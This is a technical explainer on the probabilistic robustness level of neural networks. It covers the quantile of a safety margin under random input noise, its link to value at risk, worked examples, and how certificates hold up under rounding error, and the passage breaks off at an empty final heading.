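# Probabilistic robustness levels: the quantile of a neural network's safety margin and what a high-probability safety certificate means

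## Random inputs, safe outputs and the safety margin

A probabilistic robustness level measures how safely a neural network behaves when its input varies randomly. For example, sensor noise slightly changes a camera image, and measurement error slightly changes an airspeed reading. Suppose that an engineer has decided which outputs are safe and scores each output by how far inside the safe region it lies. The probabilistic robustness level is the largest score that the output reaches or exceeds with some stated high probability, say 99 per cent. The term comes from Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*. They developed the idea further in a 2022 journal article, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*.

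Most research on certifying networks (proving how they respond to disturbed inputs) deals with adversarial inputs, in which an attacker chooses small changes to cause the worst possible output. Anderson and Sojoudi treat random noise, which nobody chooses, as a separate setting, because a worst-case guarantee is needlessly pessimistic for random noise, while a high-probability guarantee can fail completely once an attacker picks the input. They also cite earlier measurements showing that random noise can do real damage. In networks trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), small uniform noise caused error rates well above 10 per cent, and two-valued noise sometimes caused errors 100 per cent of the time.

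### The network, its input and the safe set

The trained network is a fixed function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. Its input is a random vector X with probability distribution P, called the input distribution, so all the randomness in the output f(X) comes from X. Anderson and Sojoudi allow any network architecture, as long as f is measurable (a technical condition that every continuous function meets). They need a way to draw samples from P, but not a formula for it.

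The support of P is, loosely, the set of inputs that can occur. More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it has positive probability. The support of the uniform distribution on [0, 1] is the whole interval, even though each single point has probability zero. The support of a normal distribution is the entire number line, including values so far from the mean that no one will ever observe them.

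Safety is a property of outputs. In the simplest case a single linear inequality defines the safe set: an output y is safe when aᵀy + b ≥ 0. Here a is a fixed list of weights, aᵀy is the sum of the entries of y after multiplication by those weights, and b is a fixed number. A flat boundary cuts the space of outputs in two, and the safe outputs lie on one side of it or on the boundary itself. Putting the random output into the left-hand side gives the safety margin

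Z = aᵀf(X) + b,

which is nonnegative exactly when the output is safe. (Anderson and Sojoudi call it the "safety level".) Multiplying a and b by ten leaves the safe set as it was and makes every margin ten times larger, so the sign of Z has a meaning of its own, whereas its size depends on the chosen scale. If a has length one, Z is the distance from the output to the boundary, with a minus sign on the unsafe side.

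In one of Anderson and Sojoudi's examples, a small neural network controls a system of ten linked nodes, and the controller loses each of its links at random with probability 0.2. The random input is the resulting pattern of links, and the output is the first two coordinates of the system's state after twenty time steps. They set a = (1, 0) and b = 0.05, so the system ends safely if its first coordinate is at least −0.05. A final value of 0.01 gives a margin of 0.06. Here f includes the twenty steps of the physical system as well as the network. The framework permits this because it requires only pairs of inputs and outputs from f.

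Many safe sets require several inequalities. One can treat each inequality separately, as Anderson and Sojoudi do, or take the smallest margin, which is nonnegative exactly when all the inequalities hold. This minimum is no longer a linear function of the output, but if one counts the step that computes it as an extra last layer of the network, a single linear constraint is enough again.

### How a classifier fits

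A classifier returns one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Take a fixed image x̄ that the network classifies correctly, and let X = x̄ + δ, where δ is random noise. If i\* is the true class and i is another class, the safety margin is the difference between their scores, f_{i\*}(X) − f_i(X). The vector a has a 1 in position i\*, a −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and b is 0. Suppose the image shows a 4. If the network scores "4" at 12 and "9" at 7 under one draw of the noise, the margin is 5. If the scores are 8 and 8.5 under another draw, the margin is −0.5 and the network misclassifies the image.

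Anderson and Sojoudi take the "true class" i\* to be the class that the network assigns to the clean image. If that class is wrong, a positive margin only means that the network assigns the same wrong class to the noisy image.

A positive margin against one rival class also does not rule out an error in favour of a third class. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, deal with this by comparing the predicted class with its strongest rival, whichever class that is. Their function has the opposite sign, so large values are bad, and they count a tie as a failure, whereas Anderson and Sojoudi count it as safe. A tie usually has probability zero, but a network can be constant over a whole region of inputs, and then the convention matters. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) restates the strongest-rival version almost unchanged.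 In their MNIST experiments, Anderson and Sojoudi drew one rival class at random for each image, so each of their bounds applies only to that rival.

### The worst-case level

The oldest way to summarise the margins is to take the lowest one. The worst-case level r\* is the lowest safety margin over all inputs in the support of P:

r\* = inf { aᵀf(x) + b : x in the support of P }.

The symbol inf stands for the greatest lower bound, which covers cases where the margin approaches a lowest value without reaching it. Anderson and Sojoudi call r\* the "deterministic robustness level". If r\* is nonnegative, every input in the support has a safe output, so the failure probability (the probability that a random output has a negative margin) is zero. This is the right guarantee against an attacker who can choose any input in the support.

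A very small network shows what goes wrong when nobody is attacking. Let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the network have one neuron of the ReLU type, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero: f(x) = max(0, x − 0.99). Count an output as safe if it is at most 0.0001. With a = −10000 and b = 1 the safety margin is

Z = 1 − 10000 · max(0, X − 0.99).

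For every input up to 0.99, the neuron returns zero and the margin is 1. Beyond that point, the margin falls by 1 for each further 0.0001 of input. It reaches zero at x = 0.9901 and −99 at x = 1, so r\* = −99. But X is at most 0.99 with probability 0.99, so a hundred random inputs would typically include about 99 with a margin of exactly 1. An engineer who knew only that r\* = −99 would miss this and think the network hopeless.

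The worst-case level r\* depends on P only through its support. If X exceeded 0.99 once in a billion draws instead of once in a hundred, with the same support, r\* would still be −99. For a continuous network, a negative r\* implies a positive failure probability, because some input in the support has a negative margin, all inputs close enough to it also have negative margins, and together these inputs have positive probability. But the value of r\* doesn't determine how large the failure probability is.

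The problem is worse with unbounded noise. If X is a standard normal variable and the margin is 6 + X, then r\* is minus infinity, although the margin is negative only about once in a billion draws. Images have a similar problem. When the noise on each pixel is normal and independent of the rest, the support contains every array of pixel values, including clean pictures of all the other digits. The worst-case level is then negative for any classifier that scores the rival class higher on at least one input, and a sensible classifier has to do this for some images of a "9".

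Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training it to make no errors is almost certainly infeasible, but its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to deploy. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, makes a similar point: many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable threshold. This argument assumes that someone has decided what risk is acceptable, which is a decision about the application, not the network. Given such a threshold, r\* sets a stricter standard than the application needs. It is also hard to compute, because finding the lowest margin of a large network is in general an intractable optimisation problem.

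Anderson and Sojoudi's experiments show how much the worst-case and probabilistic levels can differ on a trained network. They took two small MNIST networks, with two and three hidden layers of twenty neurons, and let each pixel vary uniformly within a given radius of its original value. The smallest radius that contains an unsafe input, which can be computed exactly for networks this small, averaged about 0.07 over ten images. At a radius of 0.1, a typical image therefore has a negative worst-case level, but their lower bounds on the margin that a random output reaches with probability 0.999 still averaged more than 10 for both networks. The gap is large, although ten images is a small sample and an individual image could have a negative bound despite the high average.

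### The distribution of the margin

The cumulative distribution function F of the margin Z is more detailed than the single number r\* and simpler than the full list of possible outputs. For any number z, F(z) is the probability that the margin is at most z. As z grows, F(z) rises from 0 to 1 and never decreases.

In the one-neuron example the whole curve fits into a few words. It is 0 for every z below −99. From there it rises along a straight line, F(z) = (z + 99)/10000, and comes close to 0.01 as z approaches 1. At z = 1 it jumps to 1, and the height of the jump, 0.99, is the probability that the margin is exactly 1. At z = 0 the curve has the value 0.0099, which is the failure probability of this network. (In general the failure probability is F(0) minus the probability that the margin is exactly zero. Here that second probability is nil.)

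The worst-case level is the margin at which this curve first rises above zero, at least for a continuous network. The curve's height at zero margin gives the failure probability. The probabilistic robustness level is the margin at which the curve passes a chosen small probability.

Nobody can write down the curve for a network of realistic size, because no simple formula captures how f transforms the input distribution. One can instead estimate the curve from samples or enclose it between bounds. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) enclose it between an upper and a lower curve that converge to the true one as the resolution of the computation increases.

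### The order in which the ideas appeared

Researchers measured neural network safety as a probability well before the term "probabilistic robustness level" appeared. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, wrote for commercial aviation and treated verification as estimating the probability of failure. A patent application from the same year, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, defines failure as a random input pushing the network's output, or its error relative to a known reference function, outside preset bounds. In 2018 Webb and colleagues measured the probability that a random input violates a stated property of the network, which could be correct classification or something else. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, measured the probability that a classifier's margin over one rival class exceeds a given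 value under random noise. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the probability that two random inputs, given that they are close together, produce outputs no farther apart than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. In 2020 Anderson and Sojoudi fixed the probability in advance and treated the margin as the unknown.

Later papers use a similar term for a different quantity. In *PRBench* and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), "probabilistic robustness" means the probability that a classifier's prediction stays the same when one image is randomly perturbed. It is close to 1 for a good classifier. The corresponding figure for the one-neuron network, the probability of a safe output, is 0.9901. Anderson and Sojoudi's level is a margin measured in the units of the network's scores, so it can take values such as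 40 or −3.

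## The level defined as a quantile of the margin

Anderson and Sojoudi define the probabilistic robustness level in one line, which is the same in both of their papers:

r̄(ε) = sup { r ∈ ℝ : P(Z ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε }.

The safety margin Z depends on the random input, so the inequality Z ≥ r holds for some inputs and fails for others. P(Z ≥ r) is the probability that it holds. A number r is admissible if P(Z ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε, where the tolerance ε is a number from 0 to 1 that the engineer fixes in advance. With ε = 0.01, for example, r is admissible if the margin is at least r with probability 0.99 or more. The symbol sup means the least upper bound, the counterpart of the inf in the worst-case level, so r̄(ε) is the upper end of the set of admissible numbers.

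Suppose that the margin of some network takes only three values: −2 with probability 0.01, 0.5 with probability 0.04, and 3 with probability 0.95. Set the tolerance at 0.02, so that an admissible r needs a probability of at least 0.98. The number 0 is admissible, because the margin is at least 0 with probability 0.99. So is 0.5, with the same probability. Any number above 0.5 fails, because only the value 3 can still reach it, and that has probability 0.95. The level is therefore 0.5. The same check at other tolerances gives

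- r̄(ε) = −2 for 0 ≤ ε < 0.01,
- r̄(ε) = 0.5 for 0.01 ≤ ε < 0.05,
- r̄(ε) = 3 for 0.05 ≤ ε < 1.

### Why a largest admissible number exists

Anderson and Sojoudi describe the level in words as the largest admissible r, but a set can have a least upper bound without having a largest member. For example, 3 is the least upper bound of the numbers below 3 but isn't one of them. If the set of admissible r had no largest member, one could guarantee every margin below r̄(ε) with probability 1 − ε, but not r̄(ε) itself. Both papers rule this out by assuming throughout that optimisation problems have solutions. For the level, this assumption is mostly unnecessary, because a short proof shows that r̄(ε) is admissible whenever it is finite and ε is below 1.

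The first step of the proof is to show that the admissible numbers form a half-line extending to minus infinity. If r is admissible and s < r, then a margin of at least r is also at least s, so P(Z ≥ s) ≥ P(Z ≥ r) and s is admissible too. When 0 < ε < 1, some r is admissible because P(Z ≥ r) tends to 1 as r falls, and large r are not admissible because P(Z ≥ r) tends to 0 as r rises. The half-line therefore has a finite upper end.

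It remains to show that the upper end, q = r̄(ε), belongs to the half-line. For every positive integer n, the number q − 1/n lies below q, so it is admissible and P(Z ≥ q − 1/n) ≥ 1 − ε. The events Z ≥ q − 1/n shrink as n grows, and their intersection is the event Z ≥ q, since a margin below q is also below q − 1/n once n is large enough. Probability is continuous along shrinking events, so P(Z ≥ q) is the limit of the probabilities P(Z ≥ q − 1/n). Each of these is at least 1 − ε, so P(Z ≥ q) is too, and q is admissible.

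The half-line and its endpoint together give a rule that is often handier than the definition:

r ≤ r̄(ε) exactly when P(Z < r) ≤ ε.

*Marginal standardization of upper semicontinuous processes* (2016), a paper on the statistics of extremes, proves this equivalence for random variables in general. It also proves that replacing "at least r" with "more than r" in the definition leaves the supremum unchanged. But the supremum may then no longer be admissible. In the three-valued example at ε = 0.05, the margin exceeds every number below 3 with probability at least 0.95, but it never exceeds 3. With "more than r", one can therefore promise any margin below 3 but not 3 itself, which the original definition allows.

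*Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) calls the corresponding fact for ordinary quantiles the "attainment property". The paper studies generalised quantiles, which replace the fixed probability with a function of the value itself. A tolerance for neural networks could vary in the same way, with 1 per cent for slightly negative margins and far less for very negative ones. For these quantiles, attainment holds for every distribution only if the function satisfies a mild continuity condition, which a constant tolerance always satisfies.

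### An upper quantile

Statistics has an older name for this number, the quantile. If the graph of the margin's distribution function F passes the height ε at a single point, the margin on the horizontal axis below that point is the ε-quantile of Z, and it equals r̄(ε).

The graph may also be flat at height ε. In the three-valued example, F equals 0.01 from −2 up to 0.5, because the margin never falls strictly between those values. Any number on the flat stretch could then be called the 0.01-quantile. Statisticians use two conventions. The lower quantile is the left end of the stretch, here −2, and the upper quantile is the right end, here 0.5. The level is the upper quantile. Wacker (2023) proves in *Please, not another note about Generalized Inverses* that the two differ exactly when F takes the value ε at more than one point. The appendix *Quantile functions* in Föllmer and Schied's textbook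 *Stochastic Finance* calls them the left-continuous and right-continuous inverse functions.

An engineer who uses the lower quantile by mistake gets a number that is never too high, so the guarantee is true but may be weaker than necessary. In the example it is much weaker, because it gives an unsafe margin of −2 instead of a safe margin of 0.5. Tolerances at which the lower and upper quantiles differ are rare, because each needs its own flat stretch of F, and a distribution function has at most countably many of those.

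For 0 < ε < 1 the level always satisfies

P(Z < r̄(ε)) ≤ ε ≤ P(Z ≤ r̄(ε)).

The left half follows from attainment. The right half holds because every r above the level has P(Z < r) > ε, and these probabilities tend to P(Z ≤ r̄(ε)) as r decreases to the level. The tolerance is therefore only an upper limit on the probability that the margin falls below the level, and that probability can be much smaller. At a tolerance of 0.04, the three-valued margin has the level 0.5 but falls below 0.5 with probability only 0.01.

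Anderson and Sojoudi remark that their notion of robustness coincides with the one that Webb and colleagues and Weng and colleagues used in 2018. They are right in substance. Both 2018 groups look for a probability, whereas r̄(ε) is a margin, but the equivalence above converts one into the other. For example, the margin falls below 4 with probability at most 0.01 if and only if r̄(0.01) is at least 4.

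### Minus the value at risk

Banks have used the same quantity for decades, with the sign reversed. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, a survey whose opening sections follow Föllmer and Schied's textbook, treat risk as a capital requirement. Let Z for a moment be the uncertain net worth of a financial position. The value at risk at level ε is the smallest amount of money m that, once added to the position, brings the probability of a negative net worth down to ε or less:

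VaR_ε(Z) = inf { m : P(Z + m < 0) ≤ ε } = −sup { c : P(Z < c) ≤ ε }.

The supremum on the right is the upper ε-quantile, so r̄(ε) = −VaR_ε(Z).

Adding m to the constant b raises every margin and the level by m, so the size of a negative level is the smallest increase in b that would bring the failure probability within the tolerance. For example, if the level is −49 at a tolerance of 0.005, b must increase by at least 49 to make the failure probability at most 0.005. For a classifier with one rival class, this is the smallest amount that would have to be added to the true class's score.

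Some finance texts define the same quantity in terms of losses. The course notes *Basic Concepts in Risk Management* define value at risk at a confidence level α close to 1 as the smallest l for which P(L > l) ≤ 1 − α, where the loss L is positive when money is lost. Setting L = −Z and α = 1 − ε gives −r̄(ε) again, so the same value at risk may be labelled 1 per cent or 99 per cent, depending on the author.

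Because of this identity, the known defects of value at risk also apply here. The best known is that it ignores how large the rare losses are, which the tail average takes into account. Another is that it can penalise diversification. Föllmer and Weber give an example in which two positions are acceptable separately but their sum isn't. Their example suggests that the same problem can arise with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks.

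Suppose two networks have the same safety constraint. Each has margin 1 except on a set of inputs of probability 0.008, where its margin is −3, and the two sets don't overlap. At a tolerance of 0.01, each network has level 1. If we average their outputs, their margins average too, because the margin is linear in the output. The ensemble then has margin −1 on both sets, whose total probability is 0.016. This exceeds the tolerance, so the ensemble's level is −1. If each network's margin on its other inputs were 4 instead of 1, the ensemble would have margin 0.5 on the two sets and would be safe everywhere. The levels of the two networks don't determine whether averaging helps or hurts.

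### The one-neuron network and a normal margin

For the one-neuron network of the previous section, F(z) = (z + 99)/10000 for margins from −99 up to 1. No single margin below 1 has positive probability, so P(Z < r) is given by the same formula, and r is admissible when

(r + 99)/10000 ≤ ε, or r ≤ −99 + 10000ε.

The bound on the right reaches 1 at ε = 0.01. The margin is never larger than 1, so the level stops there:

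- r̄(ε) = −99 + 10000ε for 0 ≤ ε < 0.01,
- r̄(ε) = 1 for 0.01 ≤ ε < 1.

At a tolerance of 0.005 the level is −49, the figure from the value-at-risk example.

A normal margin is another case with an exact answer. It occurs when the network is linear, meaning that it only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds, and the input noise is normal. Let the margin have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and let Φ be the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then P(Z < r) = Φ(r − 2), and this is at most ε exactly when r ≤ 2 + Φ⁻¹(ε). So

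r̄(ε) = 2 + Φ⁻¹(ε).

For a normal margin with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the level is μ + σΦ⁻¹(ε), which agrees with the formula that Föllmer and Weber give for the value at risk of a normal position. Φ⁻¹(ε) is negative for every ε below one half, so more noise lowers the level at every such tolerance. The worst-case level is minus infinity for any σ above zero, so it is the same for a little noise as for a lot.

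| Tolerance ε | One-neuron network | Three-valued margin | Normal margin (mean 2, s.d. 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −99 | −2 | −∞ |
| 0.001 | −89 | −2 | −1.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The ranking of the three depends on the tolerance. At 0.001 the one-neuron network looks far worse than the others. At 0.01 it has the highest level of the three, and at 0.05 the three-valued margin overtakes it. (The comparison assumes that all three margins have the same units, a condition that networks often fail to meet.)

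### How the level changes with the tolerance

Raising the tolerance ε lowers the required probability 1 − ε, so every admissible r stays admissible and the level never decreases.

The level is also continuous from the right, which means that if a sequence of tolerances decreases towards ε, their levels decrease towards r̄(ε). Any r below the limit of these levels is admissible at every tolerance in the sequence, so P(Z ≥ r) is at least 1 minus each tolerance, and hence at least 1 − ε. Every such r is therefore admissible at ε, so the limit can't be higher than r̄(ε). It can't be lower either, because the level never falls as ε rises.

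The level can jump as the tolerance increases to a given value. For the three-valued margin, the level is −2 at every tolerance just below 0.01 and 0.5 at 0.01 itself. The jump of 2.5 is the width of the gap between −2 and 0.5, where the margin takes no values. The level then stays at 0.5 over a stretch of tolerances of length 0.04, which is the probability that the margin equals 0.5. Wacker proves that, for nondecreasing functions and their inverses, flat stretches of one correspond to jumps of the other. Each gap in the range of the margin makes F flat and produces a jump of the level as high as the gap is wide. Each atom, a single value with positive probability, makes F jump and produces a flat stretch of the level as long as its probability.

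Both patterns occur in realistic networks. In the control problem of Anderson and Sojoudi, the random input is one of finitely many patterns of lost links, so the margin takes finitely many values, each an atom, and the level is a step function of ε. With continuous noise, a ReLU network that is constant over some region of inputs has an atom at its margin there. The one-neuron network has an atom of probability 0.99 at margin 1, so its level stays at 1 for all tolerances from 0.01 up to 1.

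Away from atoms and gaps, the level rises smoothly with the tolerance, and its slope is one divided by the probability density of the margin at that point. The slope is therefore steep where bad margins are thinly spread. In the one-neuron network, the bad margins have density 1/10000, so the slope is 10000, and tightening the tolerance from 0.006 to 0.005 lowers the level by 10 units. For the normal margin, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the level by less than one unit. The level at a single tolerance doesn't show how sharply it changes with the tolerance, so it helps to compute it at several.

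Föllmer and Weber describe quantiles as robust in the statistical sense that a slight change in the distribution changes them only slightly, whereas it can change a mean a lot. This does not hold at tolerances where the level jumps. If the probability of the margin −2 is really 0.0101 instead of 0.01, the level at ε = 0.01 drops from 0.5 to −2, and the conclusion changes from safe to unsafe. The same error causes no such drop at ε = 0.02. A small error in the assumed input distribution has little effect on the level unless F is flat at or very close to the height ε.

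Anderson and Sojoudi allow any ε from 0 to 1 inclusive, but at ε = 1 every r satisfies P(Z ≥ r) ≥ 0, so the supremum is infinite for every network and carries no information. Large tolerances below 1 are also of little use for safety. At ε = 0.5, for example, the level is a median of the margin and does not depend on how low the margin falls in the worse half of outcomes.

The levels at all tolerances together determine the distribution of the margin Z. If V is uniform on [0, 1], then r̄(V) has the same distribution as Z, a fact that programmers use to generate random numbers with a prescribed distribution. For the one-neuron network, V is at least 0.01 with probability 0.99, and r̄(V) is then 1, so r̄(V) equals 1 with probability 0.99, as Z does. Information about the distribution is lost only when one reports the level at a single tolerance.

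### Zero tolerance and the worst case

When ε = 0, r̄(0) is the largest number that the margin equals or exceeds with probability one, or minus infinity if there is no such number. Anderson and Sojoudi state that the worst-case level r\* never exceeds r̄(ε), and that r\* = r̄(0). They call both easy to verify and omit the proofs. The 2020 paper puts no condition on the network at this point, and the journal version requires only that f be measurable.

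The inequality always holds. It is trivial if r\* is minus infinity. Otherwise, a random input lies in the support of its distribution with probability one, and the margin is at least r\* everywhere on the support. The margin is therefore at least r\* with probability one, so r\* is admissible at every tolerance.

Measurability alone does not guarantee the equality. Suppose first that the network is continuous, and let t be any number above r\*. Some input in the support then has a margin below t. By the continuity argument from the previous section for negative margins, the margin is below t with positive probability, so t is not admissible at ε = 0. This holds for every t above r\*, so r̄(0) is at most r\*, and the two are equal.

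The equality can fail even for a single threshold neuron. Let the neuron f return 1 if its input is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], and let the margin be f(X) − 0.5. The margin is 0.5 at every positive input and −0.5 at 0. Since 0 belongs to the support of X, r\* = −0.5. But X equals 0 with probability zero, so the margin is 0.5 with probability one, and r̄(0) = 0.5. Because f is measurable, the example meets the conditions of the journal version and contradicts its claim.

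This matters little in practice. Networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons are continuous, and so is the extra layer that takes the minimum of several margins, so the equality holds for all of them. It can fail for networks with threshold neurons, or when f includes a physical system with a switch in it. Even then, r\* is still a valid lower bound on the level at every tolerance, so using it errs on the side of caution. The only inference lost is that a negative r\* proves that unsafe outputs have positive probability. More generally, changing a network's outputs on a set of inputs with probability zero leaves r̄(ε) the same at every tolerance, but changing the output at even one input can lower r\* by any amount.

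For a continuous network, r̄ is right-continuous at zero, so r̄(ε) tends to r\* as the tolerance ε shrinks to zero. The speed of convergence varies a lot. The one-neuron network's level is within 10 units of its worst case at ε = 0.001. The three-valued margin's level equals its worst case at every tolerance below 0.01. The normal margin has a worst case of minus infinity, but its level is still about −4 at a tolerance of one in a billion.

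### The scale of the level

The scale of the level is arbitrary because the scale of the margin is. Multiplying every margin by a positive constant multiplies the level by the same constant and doesn't change its sign. For example, multiplying the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer by ten changes a level of 0.4 to 4, or −0.4 to −4, but the network still predicts the same class for every image and makes the same errors under noise.

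For this reason, the raw levels of two classifiers are not comparable. A network with a level of 12 may be less robust than one with a level of 3 if the first network's scores span a wider range. Anderson and Sojoudi's bounds for two MNIST networks averaged more than 10 for both. These bounds show that each network usually keeps its prediction with some margin on its own scale, but not which network is more robust.

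Converting scores into probabilities doesn't remove the problem. With two classes, the softmax function (the usual conversion) assigns the true class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−Z)), where Z is the margin. This function is continuous and increasing, so it maps each quantile of the margin to the same quantile of the probability, and a level of 2.2 in scores becomes a level of 0.90 in probabilities. Multiplying the scores by ten before the conversion leaves the predictions unchanged, but it raises the level in scores to 22 and the level in probabilities to practically 1.

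Levels of different networks can be compared when something outside the networks fixes the units. In Anderson and Sojoudi's control problem, the output is the state of a physical system, and the margin is its first coordinate plus 0.05. Their method returned a certified lower bound of 0.0058 on the level at ε = 0.05, which certifies that the first coordinate ends at −0.0442 or higher with probability at least 0.95. A second controller for the same system, with the same safety constraint, would have a level in the same units, and the controller with the higher level would be better at that tolerance. The 0.0058 bound can't be compared with the MNIST averages because they have no common scale. Levels of one fixed network under different kinds of noise can also be compared if a and b stay the same.

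Comparing two classifiers requires quantities that don't change when the scores are rescaled, such as the sign of the level at an agreed tolerance or the failure probability. If the median margin is positive, the ratio r̄(0.01)/r̄(0.5) also works. It is the margin that the network reaches or exceeds in all but the worst 1 per cent of cases, divided by the median margin. The ratio is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, for the three-valued example and 1 for the one-neuron network.

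## When a nonnegative level certifies safety

An output is safe when its margin is at least zero, so the sign of the level decides whether the network is safe enough at a given tolerance. For every ε from 0 to 1,

r̄(ε) ≥ 0 exactly when P(Z ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

The level is nonnegative if and only if a random output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. When it is, Anderson and Sojoudi call the network "probabilistically robust". They use "safe" only for outputs and "robust" only for networks. Robustness in their sense also depends on the input distribution.

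This is the rule from the previous section, that r ≤ r̄(ε) exactly when P(Z < r) ≤ ε, with r = 0.

A finite level is itself admissible when ε is below 1. This fact, called attainment, is needed here only when the level is exactly 0. If the level is positive, some number above 0 is admissible, so 0 is admissible too. If the level is 0, no positive number is admissible, so we need attainment to conclude that P(Z ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

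Anderson and Sojoudi state without proof that a nonnegative level certifies safety. In their classifier example, they equate a nonnegative level with a probability of misclassification "less than ε". Strictly, this should be "at most ε", because the three-valued margin of the previous section has level 0.5 at ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of exactly 0.01.

### If a tie counts as a failure

The equivalence fails if "safe" means a strictly positive margin. Suppose a classifier always gives the true class and its rival the same score, so that Z = 0 for every input. Then the largest admissible r is 0 at every tolerance below 1, so the level is 0. A rule that accepts a level of 0 would certify this network, which is correct if ties count as safe. Webb and colleagues count ties as failures, so under their definition the rule would certify a network that fails on every input.

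A positive level is still sufficient under the strict convention, because the margin is at least r̄(ε), and therefore positive, with probability at least 1 − ε. A negative level still means that the network misses the tolerance. Only a level of exactly 0 is ambiguous. For example, suppose the margin is −1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Its level at ε = 0.01 is 0, and it is strictly positive with probability 0.99. A margin that is always 0 has the same level but is never strictly positive. An engineer who counts ties as failures should therefore require r̄(ε) > 0. This condition is slightly too strict, because it rejects networks like the one in the first example, which meets the tolerance.

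Exact ties can occur in real networks. In one experiment, Anderson and Sojoudi turn a network into a two-class classifier by appending a ReLU layer, which can output zero for both classes.

### The failure probability on the same curve

Let p = P(Z < 0) be the failure probability. The condition P(Z ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε is the same as p ≤ ε, so the level is nonnegative at every tolerance from p upwards and negative at every tolerance below p. Hence

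p = min { ε : r̄(ε) ≥ 0 }.

On a graph of the level against the tolerance ε, the failure probability p is the smallest tolerance at which the level is at least zero. For the one-neuron network, solving −99 + 10000ε = 0 gives p = 0.0099. For the normal margin with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, solving 2 + Φ⁻¹(ε) = 0 gives p = Φ(−2), or about 0.023. The level of the three-valued margin is never zero, but it jumps from −2 to 0.5 at ε = 0.01, so p = 0.01. More generally, the smallest tolerance with a level of at least r is P(Z < r).

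At a fixed tolerance ε, checking the sign of the level is equivalent to comparing the failure probability p with ε. The failure probability is also enough to decide whether the network is safe at any other tolerance, but it doesn't measure how far inside the safe region the safe outputs lie, which the level does for one tolerance.

### The margin as a buffer

Zakrzewski's 2004 method either certifies that the failure probability is at most ε or returns nothing. Anderson and Sojoudi compared it with their own method on the MNIST networks, using ten images per network. Both methods certified the same share of images in every setting. For the two small networks, with noise of radius 0.1 and ε = 0.001, they certified all ten images, so none of the bounds behind the high averages was negative. But a high average can include negative bounds. A larger network, with two layers of 1,024 neurons and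 noise of radius 0.5, had an average bound of 4.83 at the same tolerance, yet both methods certified only eight of the ten images.

A yes-or-no certificate shows only that the level is at least 0, whereas Anderson and Sojoudi's lower bounds for the two small networks averaged more than 10. The extra margin is useful because the deployed system may differ from the certified one.

Let Z′ be the margin of the running system, and suppose that Z′ ≥ Z − e for every input, where e is a fixed number. With probability at least 1 − ε, Z is at least r̄(ε), and so Z′ is at least r̄(ε) − e. The running system therefore has a level of at least r̄(ε) − e. If e ≤ r̄(ε), this bound is nonnegative and the certificate still holds. The errors can depend on the input in any way, as long as none of them lowers the margin by more than e. The certificate can fail if e > r̄(ε), because if every margin falls by exactly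 e, the new level is negative and the failure probability exceeds ε.

In the one-neuron network, an output is safe if it is at most 0.0001. Suppose the hardware adds 0.00005 to every output, which lowers every margin by 0.5. At ε = 0.01 the level falls from 1 to 0.5, so the certificate still holds. At ε = 0.0099 the level falls from 0 to −0.5, and the certificate fails because the failure probability is now 0.00995. For a classifier, the errors in both scores count, so the margin can fall by 2t if each score can be wrong by up to t.

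Rounding is a common source of such errors. Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network uses a floating-point format, which keeps only a limited number of digits after each operation. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) bounds how far rounding can move a classifier's margin by tracking the error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by at most roughly the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, then adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. At the last layer, Murray adds the rounding errors of the two scores, because they need not cancel. The result is a number E such that the computed margin is within E of the exact one for every input within a given distance of a test image.

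Murray uses the rounding allowance E in worst-case certificates. These take the computed margin at the test image and subtract the largest change that another input within the given distance could cause. They also subtract two rounding allowances, one for each input. For random inputs, one allowance is enough. If the random input always lies within the given distance and the floating-point format can represent it exactly, the computed margin is at least Z − E. The deployed network is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − ε whenever r̄(ε) ≥ E. If the input can fall outside the given distance with probability η, the guaranteed probability drops to 1 − ε − η.

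A network's accuracy doesn't show whether its rounding errors are small. Murray used the biases to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier, then changed the output layer's biases to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. In 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger, while accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a second image within the certified distance that the deployed network classified differently. The same search found no such image for the original network at the same distance, nor for two other normally trained networks at their usual distances.

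The bound E can also be much larger than the actual errors. On MNIST, allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified images only from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share fell from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent. Using measurements of the network in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 32.95 per cent.

No allowance for rounding is needed if f is the deployed program itself, because the sampled margins already include its rounding errors. The allowance matters when the certificate comes from an analysis in exact arithmetic, or when the deployed hardware rounds differently from the machine that ran the tests.

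### Why a lower bound is enough

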